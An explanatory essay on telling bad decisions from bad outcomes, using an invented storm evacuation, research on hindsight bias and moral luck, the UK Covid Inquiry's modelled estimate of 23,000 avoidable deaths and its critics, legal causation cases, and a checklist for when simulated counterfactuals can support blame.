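Suppose the invented county orders everyone to leave on Monday, and on Wednesday the storm turns out to sea. Twelve care-home residents have died because of the move, and no homes have flooded. At a public meeting, the daughter of one of the dead says, correctly, that her mother would be alive if the county had done nothing.

In the first model, this happened in 80% of the runs, but evacuating still had fewer expected deaths than waiting (20 compared with 30). The order may have been reasonable even though it caused 12 deaths.

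### A bad outcome and a bad decision

A decision is good if it makes sense given what the person making it knew or could have found out in time. Its outcome also depends on what the storm does next.

If the county punished officials whenever the other option would have turned out better, it would punish those who evacuated in a storm like this 80% of the time and those who waited 20% of the time. Officials who cared about their careers would wait, and on average ten more people would die in each storm than if they had evacuated.

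Judging officials by what they knew on Monday doesn't automatically clear them. Sheltering the residents while everyone else left would have led to 14 expected deaths, six fewer than evacuating everyone. If officials could have thought of that option on Monday, their order to evacuate everyone was poor. It would have been just as poor if the storm had hit, though it would have looked wise, because 52 people would have died, compared with 70 if the residents had sheltered.

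The outcome can still be evidence about the decision, but one storm is usually weak evidence. If the real chance of a hit was 20%, the storm had an 80% chance of missing. If the real chance was 8%, it had a 92% chance of missing. An official who thought the two figures equally likely before the storm should be only about 53% confident in the 8% figure after it missed. Forty deaths during the evacuation would be much stronger evidence that the model was wrong, because every run of the simulation produced 12.

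### Hindsight bias and moral luck

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once you know what happened, to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. People who were told that one of the endings had happened rated it as more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

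In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same effect using a flood scenario. Some participants decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others saw similar evidence in a mock trial after a flood, and most found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. An instruction meant to counter hindsight bias made no significant difference.

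People judge decisions by their results even when they know the odds. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, participants read about a surgeon who chose to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. They rated the decision worse if the patient died than if the patient survived, although the surgeon had the same information in both cases.

Since warnings seem to do little, hiding the outcome from reviewers is probably better. The invented county could remove anything from its decision record that reveals what the storm did, send the record to experienced officials elsewhere, and ask what they would have ordered. Some reviewers would guess that people had died, so the county should mix in records from storms that ended well.

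Even someone free of these biases faces the problem of *moral luck*, which the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel described in 1976. Suppose two county emergency managers each skip the spring inspection of a care home. A storm floods one home and kills 25 people, while the other home stays dry. The managers did the same thing, and neither controlled the storm. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two deserve equal blame, but almost everyone would blame the manager whose care home flooded more.

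One explanation is that we seldom learn about the second manager, because nobody investigates a home that stayed dry. If we did, we could blame her just as much for the skipped inspection. The first manager would still owe the families something that the second doesn't, such as an apology and help in finding out what happened. Williams also thought that someone who causes a death without any fault will, and should, feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't. An official can accept these obligations and this regret without accepting that she decided badly.

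This approach treats equally careless people the same and still takes the deaths seriously. The law only partly follows it, because a careless driver who kills someone usually faces a much heavier sentence than one who narrowly misses.

### Where the figure of 23,000 came from

Everyone saw the storm miss, so it takes no simulation to work out that the 12 residents would have survived if the county had waited. But once a government has locked down in an epidemic, what would have happened under an earlier lockdown can only be estimated with a model.

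The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation chaired by Baroness Hallett, used such a model to judge the British government. In November 2025, the inquiry reported that the compulsory lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025).

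The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Their model divides the population of each of seven English regions by age and by stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital wards. They adjusted it to match the 2020 records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results, then simulated the epidemic again with an earlier lockdown. First-wave deaths fell from an estimated 48,600 to 25,600:

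48,600 − 25,600 = 23,000.

According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how public bodies in Britain use statistics, the Inquiry itself subtracted the model's estimate from the actual number of deaths. But the 48,600 in the paper is also an estimate from the model, so the Inquiry's figure seems to be the difference between two simulated totals.

Knock and colleagues gave a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400 deaths with an earlier lockdown. If the figure of 48,600 deaths is exactly right, the earlier lockdown would have avoided between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. They also estimated that locking down a week later would have led to 132,800 deaths. The date the lockdown ended mattered much less, as two more weeks of lockdown would have prevented about 8,300 deaths before December.

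The start date matters so much because infections were multiplying. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, used a much simpler model that shows this clearly. They estimated that daily cases in England grew by a factor of about 1.21 a day at first, by 1.06 after the voluntary measures took effect, and by 0.96, a slow decline, after the compulsory lockdown did. Moving both sets of measures a week earlier removes seven days of the fastest growth:

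1.21⁷ ≈ 3.8.

The epidemic is then about 1/3.8, or 26%, of its original size, which matches the 74% fall in cases that Arnold and colleagues report. They assumed that the same share of confirmed cases would die, and so estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. They cite two other estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000 fewer deaths.

These estimates all support acting earlier, but they agree less on the number of deaths than they first appear to. Arnold and colleagues' 95% range for deaths after earlier action is about 8,900 to 14,800, entirely below Knock and colleagues' range. The studies' death counts end a month apart, but their estimates of the deaths that did occur differ by only about 2,000, so the different end dates explain little of the gap. At least one of the ranges is probably too narrow.

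### What the statistics regulator found

The Inquiry's executive summary said modelling "has established" that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths by 48%. In a letter of 19 February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, objected that this wording overstated how certain the result was. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions, and his findings were only advice because the Inquiry was outside his legal remit.

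His second objection affects what the number means. He had confirmed with Neil Ferguson, who co-authored the model and led Report 9, that the simulated alternative moved both the compulsory lockdown and the voluntary measures the government announced on 16 March. The paper hadn't made this explicit.

| | Voluntary measures begin | Compulsory lockdown begins |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 16 March | 23 March |
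| What the Inquiry's summary described | 16 March | On or just after 16 March |
| What the model simulated | 9 March | 16 March |

The difference could be large. In the Inquiry's alternative, the virus still spreads freely until 16 March, and the lockdown replaces only the week of voluntary measures. Arnold and colleagues' growth rates allow a rough estimate of the effect. Removing seven days of growth at 1.06 a day divides the peak in daily cases by 1.06⁷ ≈ 1.5, a reduction of about a third. Removing seven days at 1.21 reduces it by about three-quarters. To support its sentence, the Inquiry needed a run of Knock and colleagues' model with only the lockdown moved, and this estimate is no substitute for one.

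In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was "too definitive" and said that the Inquiry had tightened its checks on statistics in summaries. He pointed out that the more careful wording in the main report was that an earlier lockdown "could have" led to 23,000 fewer deaths. He stood by the conclusion that lockdown should have come a week earlier and that this would have saved many thousands of lives, because that conclusion was based on all the evidence and not on one model. He added that learning about the voluntary measures "does not change the position".

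Connah's reply is convincing about the word "established", since an inquiry with 166 witnesses can reach a view on timing without a precise death toll. It is less convincing about the voluntary measures, because the number describes a different choice from the one in the sentence, and more careful wording can't fix that. The model better fits another finding, reported in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, that earlier restrictions might have made the compulsory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The 23,000 figure is therefore better evidence that the government as a whole acted a week late than that it should have replaced advice with compulsory measures on 16 March.

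Most people saw the number in a short summary or a news report, where the wording was often stronger. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that the delay "may have cost lives" and that "the evidence suggests" a 48% reduction. The press release said "modelling shows". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the delay "led to" 23,000 more deaths, in a sentence that did not mention a model.

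### Were infections already falling?

Statisticians had challenged the model years before the Inquiry reported. Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt it in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* and concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using it to say how many people would have died if lockdown had started on a different date.

Their main objection is to how the model represents changes in the spread of the virus. It lets the transmission rate change direction only on 12 chosen dates, most of them dates of government action, and draws straight lines between them. In March 2020 these dates were the 16th, 23rd and 25th, with none for the advice to isolate with symptoms on 13 March or the closure of schools and pubs on 20 March. If people's contacts fell sharply midway between two of the chosen dates and then levelled off, a straight line could not show it.

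Wood and Wit replaced the straight lines with a flexible curve. They also corrected two delays, the incubation time and the time from first symptoms to hospital, to match the studies Knock and colleagues had cited. In the new version, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other person some days before the lockdown, so infections were already falling. In the original version, infections rose until the eve of lockdown.

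Other evidence supports the earlier peak. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using the usual time between infection and death, and found that fatal infections were probably falling before 24 March. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, add a survey that asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun, and the answers also point to a peak before lockdown. People misremember dates and confuse Covid with other illnesses, and working backwards from deaths depends on the assumed delays, but the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

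If Wood and Wit are right, earlier action could still have saved many lives, because infections were multiplying in early March, whatever later stopped them. They say their result does not mean lockdowns had no effect. But it suggests that the measures before the lockdown reduced transmission more than Knock and colleagues' model implies, and that lockdown alone accounts for a smaller share of any lives saved. It also counts against the Inquiry's view that infections would have kept growing without compulsion, though it can't show that people would have stayed careful for weeks without an order.

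### What different bodies have to prove

A public inquiry, a civil court and a criminal court could consider the same simulation and reasonably reach different conclusions. British law bars a public inquiry from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but an inquiry can find that a delay probably caused deaths without showing which ones. A claimant in an English civil court normally has to show that the defendant was at fault and that the fault more likely than not caused the particular loss. The prosecution in a criminal court has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

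The Ahr valley flood in western Germany shows how much a criminal case requires. About 135 people died there after heavy rain on 14 July 2021, including 12 residents of a home for disabled people in Sinzig. Prosecutors in Koblenz investigated the district head and a member of his crisis team for negligent homicide, because the district had warned people late and evacuated too few.

In April 2024, the prosecutors dropped the case. They had found serious failings in the district's preparations and crisis management. But they concluded that the flood had far exceeded anything people in the valley had experienced or could have imagined, and that they couldn't prove better decisions would have saved the victims. Under German law, someone is guilty of causing a death by failing to act only if acting would almost certainly have prevented it.

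In the invented county, the cause of the 12 deaths is clear, but people dispute whether anyone was at fault. In the Ahr valley, prosecutors found failings but couldn't connect them to the deaths with enough certainty. A simulation showing 60 fewer deaths on average with an earlier warning (an invented figure) would not have solved this, because the court would still have needed to know which people would have heard the warning, believed it and left in time.

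Italian courts faced that kind of question after the L'Aquila earthquake, when they convicted six scientists and an official and later cleared the scientists. The case concerned expert advice, not simulation. The trial judge blamed the defendants for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring the public, though people often describe the trial as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake.

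The courts heard relatives describe what their families usually did after a tremor, to connect that reassurance to particular deaths. Some said their families had always left the house and spent the night outside, but stayed indoors this time because of what they had heard. The trial judge accepted this link for 29 of the 309 deaths. The appeal court judged the scientists by what was known at the time. It held only the official responsible for the reassurance, and for only some of those deaths. Italy's highest court confirmed the result in November 2015.

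Grieving relatives can also suffer from hindsight bias, which weakens their evidence. But their evidence addresses what a particular person would have done, which an average over simulated people can't.

### Loss of chance

Even if a family can't prove that better decisions would have saved a relative, they may be able to show that those decisions would have improved her chance of survival. *Loss of chance* is the legal idea that a person can claim compensation for the lost chance itself.

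English courts have mostly refused to compensate people for a lost chance of avoiding physical injury. In a case the House of Lords decided in 1987, a hospital had missed a boy's hip injury for five days after a fall. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full compensation, but the Lords overturned the award because the fall had more likely than not already made the disability unavoidable. In 2005 they rejected, by three votes to two, a claim from a man whose chance of surviving cancer for ten years had dropped from 42% to 25% after a doctor's mistake. French courts and those in some American states do compensate for lost chances in medical cases.

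The 23,000 figure shows how odd the all-or-nothing rule can be. If everyone who would have died after earlier action also died in reality, the chance that a given first-wave victim would have survived is

23,000 / 48,600 ≈ 47%.

No family could then show that earlier action would more likely than not have saved their relative, although 23,000 of the dead would have lived. With the 74% from Arnold and colleagues, every family could show this. The range from Knock and colleagues, 21% to 67%, allows either conclusion because it extends below and above 50%. The calculation gives only a lower limit, because different people might have caught the virus if action had come earlier, and more of the actual victims would then have survived.

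Paying each family in proportion to the lost chance would avoid this jump at 50%. If 1,000 people had each lost a 47% chance of survival, each family would receive 47% of full compensation, and the total paid would match the total harm. But about 470 families would get less than half of what they were owed, and the other 530 would receive money for a death that nothing would have prevented. Courts also worry about how many new claims this approach would allow.

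Loss of chance changes only how a claimant proves harm, so she still has to show that someone was at fault. It can't support a manslaughter charge, because criminal guilt can't be divided in proportion to the chance of survival that was lost. Some countries do have separate crimes for putting people in danger.

### Checks before a simulated counterfactual supports blame

A simulated alternative that fails either of the first two checks below can't support blame. Failing one of the other checks weakens the case for blame, especially when the accusation is serious.

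1. **Describe the alternative exactly.** Give the date of each measure, and say what happens to everything else. "Lockdown a week earlier" turned out to have at least two meanings.

2. **Show that officials could have chosen it.** By the Inquiry's own account, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The simulated alternative starts the voluntary measures on 9 March. Blaming ministers for the full 23,000 therefore means arguing that they should have acted before that date. The Inquiry does criticise them for lacking urgency and for poor testing, so the argument is available, but a simulation can't supply it.

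3. **Run the model unaided on what really happened.** The method that Knock and colleagues used keeps pulling the simulated epidemic towards the recorded data. An epidemic that never happened has no data, so the alternative runs without this help. Wood and Wit point out that part of the difference between the two totals could then come from the method. The check is to run the actual policy without the help too, and see whether the model still produces about the right number of deaths.

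4. **Find out what else moves with the decision.** In Knock and colleagues' model, a single curve combines the effects of government measures, the weather and anything else that changed how the virus spread. If people grew careful in late March because they had seen reports of full hospitals, that caution might not have come a week earlier, when there were fewer reports. A simulation that moves the whole effect to the earlier date would then save too many lives.

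5. **Have someone else rebuild it.** Ferguson's team was judging a decision that its own earlier work had influenced, so an independent version is particularly useful. Wood and colleagues credit the Imperial team with publishing enough data and code for others to do this. They criticise other British models that outsiders could not practically reproduce.

6. **Test the method where someone tried the alternative.** Early in 2020, Imperial College projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if its whole population practised social distancing without a full lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died. In December 2021, British ministers declined to lock down against the Omicron variant, and far fewer people needed hospital beds than in the projections that their advisers had emphasised. These were different models from the one behind the 23,000, and they tested having no lockdown rather than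 an earlier one. They still give a reason to doubt how well such models predict what people do without an order.

7. **Keep counting after the first wave.** Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. Some of the 23,000 might then have died a few months later. Wood and colleagues add that the economic damage from the Covid response may shorten lives for years. They admit that the size of this effect is very hard to model, but a count that leaves it out assumes that it is zero.

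8. **Put the range in the same sentence as the number.** "Between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths, if the model is right" would have fitted into the Inquiry's summary. The last five words matter because the range covers only the uncertainty within the model.

9. **Judge the lucky decisions in the same way.** Critics of the Inquiry, in Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry’s Modelling Problem*, argue that counterfactual modelling is particularly vulnerable to hindsight bias. One reason is that people usually commission it only after a disaster. If the invented county had waited and the storm had missed, nobody would have died and nobody would have asked for a simulation. The county should rerun a few of those decisions as well, chosen at random, and hold the officials who made them to the same standard.
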